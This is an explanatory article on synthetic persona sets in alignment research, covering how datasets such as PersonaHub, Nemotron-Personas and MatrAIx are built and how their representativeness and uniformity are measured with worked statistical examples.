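# Synthetic persona sets in alignment research: how representative and how varied they are

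## What is a synthetic persona set, and why do alignment researchers use one?

A persona, or profile, is a written description of a real or invented person that a researcher gives to a language model so that it answers as that person would. A synthetic persona set is a collection of these profiles meant to represent a target population, such as American adults or the users of a medical chatbot. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems act as people want. People want different things, and asking thousands of them about every new model is slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a language model answer as each persona in a set instead.

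### One persona, in three steps

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built a set of 1,586 personas to test pluralistic alignment, the aim of making AI systems serve people whose values differ. One of the personas is a 73-year-old woman who was born in the Philippines and is now a US citizen. She is married, has a bachelor's degree and an income of $178,900, and used to be a manager. She is a Christian, a liberal and a Democrat. Her openness and extraversion are "extremely high", and her conscientiousness is low. She gardens, reads, and moves her hands when she talks.

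To decide who would be in their persona set, Castricato and colleagues drew on the US Census Bureau's records of individual survey respondents, so that traits like age, ancestry and income would come in realistic combinations. They then used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to remove the profiles that looked inconsistent, about 8.5% of the total. A model may flag a real person with an odd mix of traits as inconsistent, so this kind of filter could remove some of the unusual people a researcher most wants to keep. The set also has to match the population being studied. This one includes a ten-year-old girl in third grade, listed as too young to have political views, who belongs in a set representing US residents but not in one representing voters.

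The next step is to write the profiles, adding details that a census doesn't record, such as hobbies. Castricato and colleagues sampled personality scores using published frequencies from a personality questionnaire, took quirks and mannerisms from a hand-made list, and used GPT-4 to fill in the open-ended parts, such as lifestyle. The habits of the model that fills in these parts, called the writing model, end up in the set. The 73-year-old is "active and outdoorsy" and spends her free time gardening or reading, while the ten-year-old is "active and curious" and spends hers drawing or reading. Two similar profiles don't establish a pattern, but a thousand this similar would be a problem, and comparing their ages and incomes with the census would not reveal it.

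The last step is to have a model, the answering model, respond as each persona. For this dataset, GPT-4 answered a question without seeing any profile, then rewrote its answer to suit, say, the retired manager. The dataset records the rewritten version as the one she prefers. There are 200 such pairs per persona, 317,200 in all. When GPT-4 played the personas and chose between the two versions, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time, but this mostly checks GPT-4 against itself. In a better check, 80 human participants imitated 20 of the personas, and GPT-4's choices agreed with theirs fairly well. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. But because the participants were also imitating the personas, their agreement with GPT-4 is evidence of a shared idea of what such people would like, and real people with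 those profiles might like something else.

The rewriting step can easily give every persona the same trait. For example, GPT-4's prompt described every persona as someone who prefers short answers and will hate long ones, so all 1,586 personas share that preference regardless of their profiles.

### What the sets are for, and why researchers don't just ask people

Researchers often use persona sets to create training data. A maths problem written for a nurse differs from one written for a truck driver, so personas are an easy way to add variety. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of an open model, lists about 285,000 persona-driven prompts across five collections for mathematics, Python and precise instruction-following. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) varied style instead. They took existing chatbot conversations and had a model rewrite the user's messages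 as one of 743,010 personas might have typed them, with that persona's typos, punctuation and habits of switching languages. This produced about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages.

Personas also supply preference labels, as in the Castricato dataset, and serve as simulated users, where the answering model talks to the system under test or operates it. Researchers also use personas to test chatbots, by asking the same question on behalf of different personas and checking whether the help gets worse for some of them (bias) or adapts to each of them (personalization). *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 persona studies and found that personalization was the most common task, at 44%.

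The most obvious attraction is cost. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, simulated thousands of survey respondents and paid between $29 and $1,428 per study in model fees. Speed comes with it. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, a system for testing products on simulated users, put the difference at weeks for a human study against hours for a first screening. MatrAIx also shows how far the scale has gone, with 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every person alive, each described on up to 1,290 attributes. (The actual experiments came to 18,189 trials.)

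Synthetic personas also avoid the privacy problems of using real people's data, because the people they describe are invented. Detailed records of real people's beliefs and habits are expensive to gather and legally awkward to share.

Repeatability may be the strongest reason to use a persona set in alignment work. Castricato and colleagues took their questions from PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with language models and their ratings of the replies. PRISM's participants rated the models available at the time, and researchers can't bring them all back for every new model, but a persona set is always available.

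The case for synthetic personas is even stronger when studying people in distress. *Lost in Delusion* tested six chatbots in 16-turn conversations with simulated users built from 30 vulnerable personas, some of them delusional. It would be hard to justify asking a real person in that state to repeat the same conversation with one chatbot after another. *SimAI* (2026) adds a practical reason, which is that the risk develops over long interactions that are difficult to study repeatedly with real users. The existing alternative is to have psychologists play the patients.

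A repeatable result can still be wrong, and it repeats only while the answering model stays the same. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had simulated customers bring retail tasks to an AI agent. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. It found that the simulated users were more uniform and more cooperative, volunteering more information at the start and pushing back less when things went wrong.

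### From product design to "silicon samples"

Personas come from software design, where Alan Cooper popularized them in the late 1990s. By Cooper's account, a few interviews suggested that the users of one product fell into three groups, so Cooper invented a persona for each: Chuck, Cynthia and Rob. Chuck used ready-made report templates, Cynthia also wrote her own, and Rob ran the IT. The personas helped a team keep its users in mind, and for that the team didn't need to know what share of customers each one represented.

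Personas entered chatbot research on a large scale with Persona-Chat, a dataset that Zhang, Dinan and colleagues built to give chatbots a consistent personality (*Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, 2018). Crowd workers invented 1,155 characters and described each in about five short sentences. The example they were shown was a vegetarian who likes swimming and whose father used to work for Ford. Other workers then played these characters in 10,907 conversations. These characters, too, did not represent any population, which matters because later persona studies have often reused them.

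The step from characters to populations came with Argyle and colleagues. Their "silicon sample" is a set of simulated survey respondents, each with a first-person backstory assembled from one real respondent's answers: race, gender, age, party, ideology and so on. The reasoning fits in one line. Let B be a backstory and V a vote. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories B.

A language model on its own gets P(B), the distribution of backgrounds, wrong because the people who write text on the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate. So the researcher takes P(B) from a good survey and uses the model only for P(V | B), how a person with that background would vote. This corrects the mix of people in the set, but the method still depends on the model already being right about how they would vote.

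Whether they are right is what Argyle and colleagues called algorithmic fidelity: how accurately the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in real groups of people. They set four criteria:

- readers cannot tell the model's responses from human ones
- readers can infer the respondent's background from the response
- the response follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content
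- the responses show the same relationships among traits, attitudes and behaviour as human data

The tests used GPT-3, a 2020 model that predates the training that turns today's models into assistants, so the results are dated, but they were strikingly close to the human data. Judges thought people had written 61.2% of GPT-3's word lists about Democrats and Republicans, compared with 61.7% of the lists that people had in fact written. The simulated vote share for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among the real respondents. For the 2020 election, GPT-3 matched the individual respondent's vote 89% of the time.

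That last figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because the backstories included party and ideology, and someone who calls himself a strong Republican is easy to predict. The match was 97% among strong partisans but only 53% among pure independents, barely better than a coin toss. Argyle and colleagues fairly pointed out that independents are hard for anyone to predict, but they are also the people for whom predictions had to rely on the rest of the backstory.

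A table in their appendix shows a more worrying result, from an experiment in which GPT-3 had to supply a missing trait from a respondent's other answers. On average, the associations between traits were about as strong as in the human data, but the proportions of people with each trait were not close. GPT-3 made 97% of the respondents white and 76% of them male, when the actual figures were 80% and 48%. It gave almost nobody a graduate degree, though a fifth of them had one. With the randomness of its output set almost to zero, it made every respondent white.

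The question remains open with newer models. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each from one respondent to a European survey, and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. The two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, came closer to the typical answer for a profile than real people with that profile did, but their answers correlated with the actual person's at only 0.28 and 0.26. Argyle and colleagues never promised a match for individuals. But Suchecki and Florès also found that the profile accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's, with simulated people from the same background disagreeing with one another much less than real people do.

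### Representative and varied are different things

Representativeness is how closely the traits or answers in a set match their distribution in the target population. Homogeneity is too little variation among the personas, or among their answers, compared with real people. A perfect copy of the population would be neither unrepresentative nor homogeneous, but an imperfect set can be either one without the other.

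A persona set can match the census while its answers all lean one way. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 personas per US state from census data on age, sex, race and state in combination. The simulated 2024 presidential election came closest to the real one when the profiles contained only those traits. They then had the model expand each profile into a free-form life story. In one run, with Llama 3.1 70B both writing the stories and answering as the personas, every state went Democratic, even though the census traits were as representative as before.

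Simulated answers can also be varied without being representative, which is easier to miss. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models each play the same 1,144 personas and answer a 44-item personality questionnaire, then compared the results with the answers of 2,058 people. One model, MiniMax-M2-Her, did very well on variety. Its answers were evenly spread and differed from one another in more independent ways than the human answers did. But only 6% of the real people had a simulated respondent with answers close to theirs. The problem was in the model's answers rather than in the personas, which were deliberately unusual mixtures of traits, because another model playing the same personas reached 80%.

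Most of the other models had the opposite problem, which Xiao and colleagues call persona collapse, in which differently described personas give answers that cluster in a small part of the human range. Raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely helped. If that holds at larger scales, a set of 8.3 billion personas is no less prone to collapse than a set of a thousand.

### Right proportions, or everyone present

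How much either fault matters depends on the use. A researcher who wants to know what share of Americans would accept some chatbot policy needs the right proportions, and so does anyone who presents a set's preferences as the public's. A safety test can use a less representative set. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used just five kinds of persona: people with depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and members of the incel community. They would be a very poor sample of users, but they suit a search for dangerous replies because these are the people whom a bad reply could hurt most, or push towards hurting others.

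Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) call the two goals density matching and support coverage in *Persona Generators*. Density is how common each kind of person is, and support is the full range of kinds that occur, however rarely. The researchers argue that rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the failures that matter in a stress test, yet including them barely improves the match to the population's proportions. If a kind of user makes up one person in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 personas drawn in the correct proportions has about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of containing none.

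Other uses fall in between. Training data mostly needs variety, and its makers sometimes give up realistic proportions on purpose. Doan and colleagues noticed that the models writing their personas kept making Swiss people watchmakers and software engineers, so they drew occupations independently of region. That removes the stereotype, but also any real connection between where people live and what they do. This is reasonable if the goal is varied chat messages, but it would distort an opinion poll run on the same personas.

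If a researcher has to choose between covering the full range of people and getting their proportions right, there is a case for covering the range first. Paglieri and colleagues point out that a set which covers everyone can be re-sampled to fit any target proportions, by drawing the common kinds of people more often and the rare kinds less. But re-sampling can't add a kind of person missing from the set. To match a real population, the researcher also has to know the true proportions, for combinations of traits as well as for single ones. And re-sampling only changes how often each persona is used, so if the answering model gives the same reply for the depressed user and the cheerful one, it can't make the answers more varied.

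## How are persona sets built?

Every persona mixes facts from data with details that a model made up. The source of each detail limits what a researcher can conclude from the set. For example, a set whose ages come from a census can support a claim about ages, but if a model made up the hobbies, they are mostly evidence about the model.

### Profiles inferred from web text

*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes PersonaHub, a collection of about a billion short profiles from the Chinese technology company Tencent. The researchers gave a language model pieces of web text and asked who was likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. The model inferred a paediatric nurse from a clinical guideline on giving injections to children, and a gaming enthusiast from a forum poll about mobile battle games. The researchers asked for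 descriptions as specific as possible, and most were one or two sentences long.

In this step, which Ge and colleagues call text-to-persona, a model invents a person based on a real document. They had no record of who wrote or read the guideline, so the nurse is the model's guess at a plausible reader.

Some people rarely come up as the likely reader of a text, and Ge and colleagues give children, beggars and behind-the-scenes film crew as examples. To include such people, they added a persona-to-persona step, in which the model names someone in a close relationship with an existing persona. From the paediatric nurse, the model gets to a child with a chronic illness, a colleague who supports young patients and a sales representative for medical supplies. They repeated this step six times for each persona, citing the theory that six steps of acquaintance connect any two people. That theory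 is about real acquaintances, though, and a chain of a model's guesses may not reach as far. The beggar in PersonaHub, for example, is a model's guess at someone a shelter worker would help.

Ge and colleagues next removed near-duplicates, first by comparing the words of the profiles and then by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They kept only one of any two profiles that scored above 0.9 for similarity. That left 1,015,863,523 personas, which they describe as about 13% of the world's population.

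The comparison is only between two counts. Web pages don't correspond one-to-one with people, so a topic with a million pages can produce far more personas than a topic with ten. Removing near-duplicates then discards most of the information about how common each kind of person is. A country has many nurses who fit the same one-sentence description, and a set that matched the country would have to keep them all.

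None of this matters much for Ge and colleagues' main goal, which was to produce varied training data. Maths problems written for these personas helped a small model reach 65% on a standard maths test, matching a GPT-4 model of the time. But Ge and colleagues also suggest that governments could use the personas to predict how the public will respond to new laws, and nothing about how the personas were built supports that use.

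Most researchers can't use the full set of one billion personas. Ge and colleagues first released 200,000, about 0.02% of the total, and added 370 million "expert" personas in February 2025. The expert personas outnumber the first release by 1,850 to 1, so a random sample of all the public personas will consist almost entirely of experts.

The short profiles also lack most of the information a pollster would want. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) shows one way to add it. Its prompt tells a model to supply a name, birth year, gender identity, education, occupation, economic status and marital status wherever a PersonaHub profile lacks them, and to add hobbies and habits if the profile needs them "to make it look real and reasonable". The resulting ages and income brackets look like census data, but they come from the model's associations with, for example, nurses. *Personas with Attitudes*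 (2024) reports that some of the original profiles describe groups or institutions, and a model following this prompt would presumably invent personal details such as marital status for those too.

*Synthia* (2025) keeps a closer link to real people by writing its personas from the posts of users of Bluesky, a social network.

### Census records with a model's additions

Castricato and colleagues started with records of people from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey rather than with text. The Bureau publishes most of its results as tables, which show, for example, how many people are in each age group or have a bachelor's degree. It also publishes a file of individual responses, called microdata, in which each row lists one person's age, education, income and other details.

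The table below uses an invented town of 1,000 adults to show why the rows are so valuable. The "real" columns count the town's adults. The "sampled" columns give the counts a researcher should expect if they know only the totals and draw each persona's age and education separately.

| Age | Real: degree | Real: no degree | Sampled: degree | Sampled: no degree | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 | 2 | 98 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
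| 22–64 | 318 | 332 | 260 | 390 | 650 |
| 65 and over | 80 | 170 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| All | 400 | 600 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The totals for each trait on its own are the marginal distributions, or marginals. The counts for each combination are the joint distribution. Independent sampling assumes that

P(age, education) = P(age) × P(education).

In the town, 10% of adults are 18 to 21 and 40% have a degree, so a researcher who samples age and education independently should expect 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 40 young graduates among 1,000 personas. The correct number is 2. In total, 116 of the personas have the wrong combination of age and education, but checking each trait separately against the census would not reveal the error, because the distribution of each is exactly right on its own. A researcher testing how a chatbot treats young people without a degree would have 60 such personas instead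 of 98. The correct formula is P(age) × P(education | age), which requires knowing how education varies with age.

Copying whole rows of survey microdata preserves how traits combine in real people without a formula, but only for traits that the survey asked about. Castricato and colleagues chose survey attributes that rarely contradict one another, and drew a replacement for each profile that GPT-4 rejected. But they added personality scores and mannerisms from other sources, so a profile's income and personality don't come from the same person, and any connection between them is an assumption.

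GPT-4 generated details such as lifestyle because it is hard to write a sampling procedure for traits that depend on combinations of other traits and have no fixed list of possible values. To spread the coverage, several broad categories were picked for each persona, and GPT-4 filled them in.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) follows the same two stages. It takes age, gender, education, occupation, region, income and capital gains or losses from census data, which it calls the skeleton, and a language model adds the rest. The paper describes the resulting population as adhering strictly to the real joint distribution, but at best this is true only of the skeleton. In the finished set, the relationship between income and hobbies depends on which hobbies the language model associates with rich people.

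Researchers sometimes deliberately remove a correlation found in real data. Castricato and colleagues took their questions from PRISM, where topics correlated with the kinds of people who raised them. They paired questions with personas at random because, they argue, a model could otherwise learn to link each topic with the group that most often raises it, and do well without learning anything about the individual user.

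### Statistical models of a population

Copying rows from a survey can only reproduce people who took it, and it requires a file of individual responses. The alternative is to build a statistical model from published tables. The model stores the probability of each trait given a few others, such as education given age, and generates a new person by sampling one trait at a time.

NVIDIA builds its Nemotron-Personas sets this way and uses them heavily to train its own language models. *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, by NVIDIA researchers Meyer and Corneil, gives an example of what independent sampling produces: a three-year-old surgeon in Singapore who has been married for 30 years and lives alone. Asking a language model for a population doesn't work well either. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025), a language model working alone typically produces a bell curve of ages,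 which no country has. The statistical model follows the real age distribution and captures finer patterns, such as the share of people with no more than a high-school education, which falls across age groups and then rises again among the oldest.

Meyer and Corneil describe four stages, and statistics drive only the first two.

1. A program draws five personality scores, for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. It turns each score into one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and each label has a fixed description.
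2. The statistical model draws the demographic traits: age, sex, education, occupation, marital status, place and so on.
3. A language model reads all this and writes the person's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies.
4. A second call to a language model turns everything into short descriptions of the person as a worker, a traveller, a cook, a patient and so on.

Five labels for each of five traits allow 5⁵ = 3,125 different personalities, so each would appear 320 times on average in a set of a million personas. Meyer and Corneil describe drawing everyone's scores from the same bell curve, which gives a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old the same chance of being very conscientious.

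The prompt for the patient description asks for "very specific health conditions", but none of the sampled traits is about health, so the number of personas with diabetes depends on the writing model. A developer who tested a medical chatbot on these personas would be using realistic ages, but the illnesses would not be based on any sampled data.

Advertised sizes can also overstate the number of distinct people. NVIDIA advertises 6 million personas in *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025), but the dataset has 1 million records, each with six descriptions of the same invented person. The extended edition has 9 million personas because it describes each person in nine ways, but it has no more people. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* for India lists 21 million personas in 3 million records.

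No statistical model can include every combination. Twenty traits with five values each already allow about 95 trillion combinations, far more than there are people to count. The builders have to assume that some traits don't affect each other, and NVIDIA, to its credit, states several of these assumptions:

- In the US set, occupation doesn't depend on zip code once education, age and sex are fixed. A 40-year-old man who left school at 18 is as likely to be a fisherman in Kansas as on the coast of Maine.
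- In the Japanese set, according to NVIDIA, occupation doesn't depend on education once prefecture and sex are fixed. Taken literally, the male doctors of Tokyo have the same mix of qualifications as its male taxi drivers.
- In the Korean set, sex, income, education and field of study each affect occupation separately. The documentation, NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale*, gives the combined effect of sex and field of study as an example of what the model omits. An engineering degree therefore changes a woman's chance of each job by the same factor as a man's.

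These were reasonable ways to handle the tables each country publishes, but a researcher who compared the link between education and work across the three sets would be comparing three assumptions about that link.

### MatrAIx and its sampling rule

The same problem is much larger in MatrAIx, where each synthetic record has 1,290 attributes and no survey covers them all. Li and colleagues arranged the attributes in a graph, where an arrow from one attribute to another means that the program uses the first when it samples a value for the second. They added an arrow where a source reports one attribute broken down by another, such as education by age. A language model also suggested arrows they might have missed, and people accepted or rejected each suggestion.

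To draw an attribute, the program gives every possible value v a score:

score(v) = prior(v) × adjustment(v) × mask(v)

The prior is the share of the whole population with value v. The adjustment raises or lowers the prior according to what the program has already drawn for this person. For each relevant attribute, the program takes the share of people with that attribute who have value v and divides it by the prior. The adjustment is the product of these ratios. The mask is 0 if a rule forbids the combination and 1 otherwise. The program then divides each score by the sum of the scores to get probabilities.

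Li and colleagues give an example with made-up numbers. The program has drawn English as a person's primary language and North America as their region, and next draws their proficiency in English.

| Proficiency | Prior | Among English speakers | Among North Americans | Adjustment | Mask | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Basic | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.178 | 1 | 0.053 | 2.8% |
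| Fluent | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.680 | 1 | 0.420 | 22.4% |
| Native | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 9.333 | 1 | 1.400 | 74.7% |

For "native", the ratios are 0.60 / 0.15 = 4 and 0.35 / 0.15 = 2.33, which multiply to 9.33. Multiplying by the prior of 0.15 gives a score of 1.4. The scores add up to 1.873, so the probability of "native" rises from 15% to 1.4 / 1.873, or about 75%.

The mask removes contradictions. Without it, about one in 280 of these personas would have English as their primary language but no proficiency in it. Having English as a primary language with only basic proficiency is unusual but possible, so the program still generates such personas, but rarely.

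Written rules are a better way to treat unusual people than asking a language model which profiles look inconsistent, because anyone can read a rule and check whether it excludes real people. That is much harder to do with a model's judgement. Li and colleagues ran about 10 billion generated records through 21 further rules against contradictions, which rejected 239,310, or one in 42,000. GPT-4 rejected about one in twelve of the Castricato profiles. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the MatrAIx mask had already prevented many contradictions.

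A less obvious weakness of the adjustment is that multiplying the two ratios treats language and region as independent once a person's level of English proficiency is known. The two overlap, since most people in North America speak English. If region makes no difference to proficiency once the primary language is known, the right share of native speakers is 0.60 out of the 0.98 that the mask allows, or 61%. The rule gives 75% because it counts much of the same evidence twice.

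Li and colleagues can weaken any ratio by raising it to a power below 1, and a power of 0 for region would give the 61%. But someone has to choose the power. A table of proficiency by language and region together would show which power is right, and the rule exists because such tables are often missing.

The full graph has 6,999 arrows and 18 hidden factors, such as financial security, which the program samples first so that related attributes vary together. Its 1,308 nodes form about 855,000 possible pairs, so fewer than 1% are directly linked. The other pairs can still be related through attributes they both depend on, but otherwise the program treats them as unrelated. That must be roughly true for many pairs, but a missing arrow can also mean that nobody has published a table relating the two attributes.

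Li and colleagues treated synthetic records that matched on 14 attributes as duplicates and kept one from each group, which removed about 253 million. As with PersonaHub, this leaves fewer of the most common kinds of people. They then cut another 1.35 billion records to reach the total they wanted, 8.3 billion. Only about 2.2 million of these, or 0.03%, come from real people.

### Records of real people

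A researcher can use a real person's answers as the profile instead of inventing a person. Twin-2K-500, a dataset made for this, contains answers from more than 2,000 people to more than 500 questions. Each person's record comes in three forms: the full text of the survey with their answers, a short summary, and a structured file that makes it easy to leave out particular questions.

The survey ran in four waves, and the fourth repeated some earlier questions. A researcher can therefore build the profile from the questions that weren't repeated, have a model answer the repeated ones, and compare the model's accuracy with the person's own consistency. If people give the same answer twice only 80% of the time, a model that matches their first answer 80% of the time does about as well as they do.

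When each profile is based on one real person, researchers don't have to assume how traits combine, because even the strangest combinations belong to someone real. The silicon samples of Argyle and colleagues and the European profiles of Suchecki and Florès also have this advantage.

The disadvantage is that the set can't be more representative than the people who took part, and people willing to answer 500 questions are probably not typical. A profile also contains only what the survey asked. If the researcher asks about something else, the answering model still has to invent the missing details, but it does so while answering, so they don't appear in the profile. Some researchers instead use long interviews, which let people raise things a survey would miss.

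Personas built from survey records can contain very little information. MatrAIx includes respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, but Li and colleagues used only 18 of the survey's variables and left the other attributes blank. This is more honest than having a model guess them, but it means almost all of each respondent's 1,290 attributes are empty.

When personas are built from ordinary writing, a model has to extract the traits. For MatrAIx, Li and colleagues had models read Wikipedia biographies and Amazon customers' review histories, and assign a value to an attribute only where the text supported one. Product reviews rarely mention traits such as education, so some of the values are inferred. Six people rated 100 of the extracted profiles and gave them an average of 4.1 out of 5. The criterion with the lowest average, 3.8, was whether a profile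 avoided claiming more than its source supported.

### What is in the million MatrAIx personas

Most users of MatrAIx will see only its public release of 999,847 records, which combines nearly all of these methods.

| Source | Records | Share | Where the traits come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | 323,438 | 32% | A model's reading of the biography |
| Stack Overflow developer survey | 113,120 | 11% | Survey answers |
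| Amazon reviewers | 97,915 | 10% | A model's reading of the reviews |
| General Social Survey | 63,532 | 6% | Survey answers |
| PRISM participants | 1,487 | 0.1% | Survey answers and a model's reading of self-descriptions |
| Volunteers | 355 | 0.04% | Their own answers to the MatrAIx questionnaire |
| Synthetic personas | 400,000 | 40% | The sampling rule |

About 60% of the records come from real people, but very unusual ones. Nearly a third of all records in the release are for people with a Wikipedia biography, which generally requires having done something notable. Another 11% are for people who answered a survey for software developers, who make up well under 1% of the world's population.

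The General Social Survey samples American adults carefully, but the file that Li and colleagues cite covers 1972 to 2024. Each round includes only a few thousand people, so 63,532 records must include many from past decades. A persona based on a 1975 record may have the right age and education but hold views about marriage or computers that few people hold now.

The 355 volunteers are the only people in the release who were given the full questionnaire, so their answers are the only direct evidence there of how all 1,290 attributes go together in real people. Li and colleagues recruited them through social media posts and university mailing lists and didn't verify their answers. The records of 272 volunteers have an answer to every question. Answering every question would take about an hour and three quarters at five seconds each, but participants could skip a whole category and have the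 website fill it with neutral defaults, so some of these records may include answers the volunteers didn't give.

Li and colleagues knew that the real records weren't representative, so they used the synthetic ones to compensate. They took published world statistics on four attributes: age, region, gender, and whether people live in cities or the countryside. For each value of each attribute, they then worked out how many synthetic personas they needed:

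synthetic needed = target share × (real records + 400,000) − real records with that value

Here "real records" means only those where the attribute is known. The program then selected 400,000 synthetic personas that came as close as possible to all the targets at once.

Suppose that every real record gives a gender and that a quarter of the records, a hypothetical figure, are of women. That makes about 150,000 women. A release that is half women needs about 500,000, so 350,000 of the 400,000 synthetic personas have to be women. The finished set has the right number of women and men, but 70% of the women are synthetic, compared with 10% of the men.

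Matching the totals has therefore created a false difference between the sexes. In this example, most of the men are real people from the sources above, such as programmers and people with Wikipedia pages, while most of the women come from the sampling rule. If a chatbot treated the two groups differently, the researcher couldn't tell whether it was responding to gender, to fame or programming, or to how the profiles were made.

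So the calibration, where it succeeds, guarantees only that each of the four attributes has about the right proportions among the records that include it. It doesn't guarantee the right proportions for combinations of the four, or for other attributes such as occupation, education and income. A set can have the right number of people over 65 and the right number in sub-Saharan Africa, but far too many who are both. Li and colleagues call the result a best-effort match to four marginals and warn that a group of MatrAIx personas is not a probability sample of any real population.

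Even matching on the four isn't always possible. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, but the General Social Survey's respondents alone make up more than 6% of the release, so no choice of synthetic personas can bring the American share down to 4%. If those records have no region filled in, the calibration doesn't count them, but the set still has too many Americans.

Although the 400,000 synthetic personas aren't famous people or developers by design, they are skewed the other way when used alone, because Li and colleagues selected them to offset the skew of the real records. In the example where a quarter of the real records are women, 87% of the synthetic personas would be women.

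## How can one measure whether a set is representative or too uniform?

Any measure of representativeness compares personas with real people, so it works only for traits and answers on which someone has collected real data. The simplest measure is the share of personas that would have to change for the set to match the population. Statisticians call this the total variation distance, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the persona shares and the population shares. In the invented town above, 116 of the 1,000 personas had the wrong combination of age and education, so the distance is 0.116. For either trait alone, it is 0.

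### The alignment score

Total variation distance ignores the order of answers, so it suits traits with no natural order, such as region, better than survey answers, which usually have one. Suppose every real respondent answers "a great deal" to a question whose other options are "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". The distance is 1 whether the personas all answer "a fair amount" or all answer "not at all", though the second error is much worse.

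Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, therefore used the Wasserstein distance, W, which also takes account of how far the answers have to move. Number the options from 1 to N. W is the average number of steps per respondent needed to turn one distribution into the other by the cheapest route. The alignment score for a question is

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

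and the overall score is the average over all questions. In the example, W is 1 for "a fair amount" and 3 for "not at all", so the scores are 0.67 and 0.

The real answers came from OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with the distribution of answers for the US public and for 60 demographic groups. They used it to test language models with no persona or with a single group label in the prompt, but the same formula works for a persona set. Li and colleagues applied the formula to the personas whose simulated election went Democratic in every state. With only two candidates, W is the gap between the simulated and real vote shares, so if a candidate gets 60% in the simulation and 50% in the real election, the score is 0.9.

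With more options, W is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. If people's answers to a five-option question split 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%, and the personas' split 0, 5, 90, 5 and 0%, the running totals are 10, 30, 70 and 90% for the people and 0, 5, 95 and 100% for the personas. The gaps are 10, 25, 25 and 10 points, so W = 0.70 and the score is 1 − 0.70/4 = 0.825.

That result seems respectable, even though nine out of ten personas in the set give the same answer. The table compares the set with three others, all measured against the same people.

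| Personas' answers, options 1 to 5 | Mean | Alignment score | Effective options | Matches with a random person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 40, 20, 10% (a perfect copy) | 3.0 | 1.00 | 3.85 | 26% |
| 0, 5, 90, 5, 0% (nearly all neutral) | 3.0 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 38% |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20% (random answers) | 3.0 | 0.90 | 5.00 | 20% |
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 50% (two extreme camps) | 3.0 | 0.70 | 2.00 | 10% |

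All four have the right average, which is why a correct average is such weak evidence. And personas that answer at random get 0.90.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, showed that this is a practical problem. They put 25 census questions to 43 models and found that the answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, with models favouring whichever option was labelled A. When they averaged over all the orderings, the answers tended towards an even split. The models then seemed to "represent" best the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. For example, random answers don't resemble the opinions of either the people in the table or a group that splits 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5%, but they score 0.90 against the first and only 0.69 against the second.

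An alignment score needs a baseline. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, calculated the score that random answers would get on the same questions, which takes little effort and should be standard. Santurkar and colleagues instead used a human baseline, scoring each of the 60 groups against the whole US public. Even the least typical group came closer to the public than any of the nine models did.

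### The effective number of answers

The alignment score falls both when the answers are in the wrong place and when they vary too little. To measure variety by itself, Xiao and colleagues used the inverse Simpson index, which gives the effective number of options in use:

E = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

where p₁ is the share of respondents choosing option 1, and so on. For the people in the table this is 1 / (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 1 / 0.26 = 3.85. Their answers are as varied as if they had spread themselves evenly over 3.85 options. For the nearly neutral personas it is 1 / (0.0025 + 0.81 + 0.0025) = 1.23.

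E does not depend on which options people choose. It is 2 for two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale, and also for a set split evenly between options 3 and 4. The variance differs between these cases. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) divides the variance by the squared length of the scale to average it over questions with different numbers of options. That gives 0.075 for the people, 0.006 for the neutral personas and 0.25 for the two camps.

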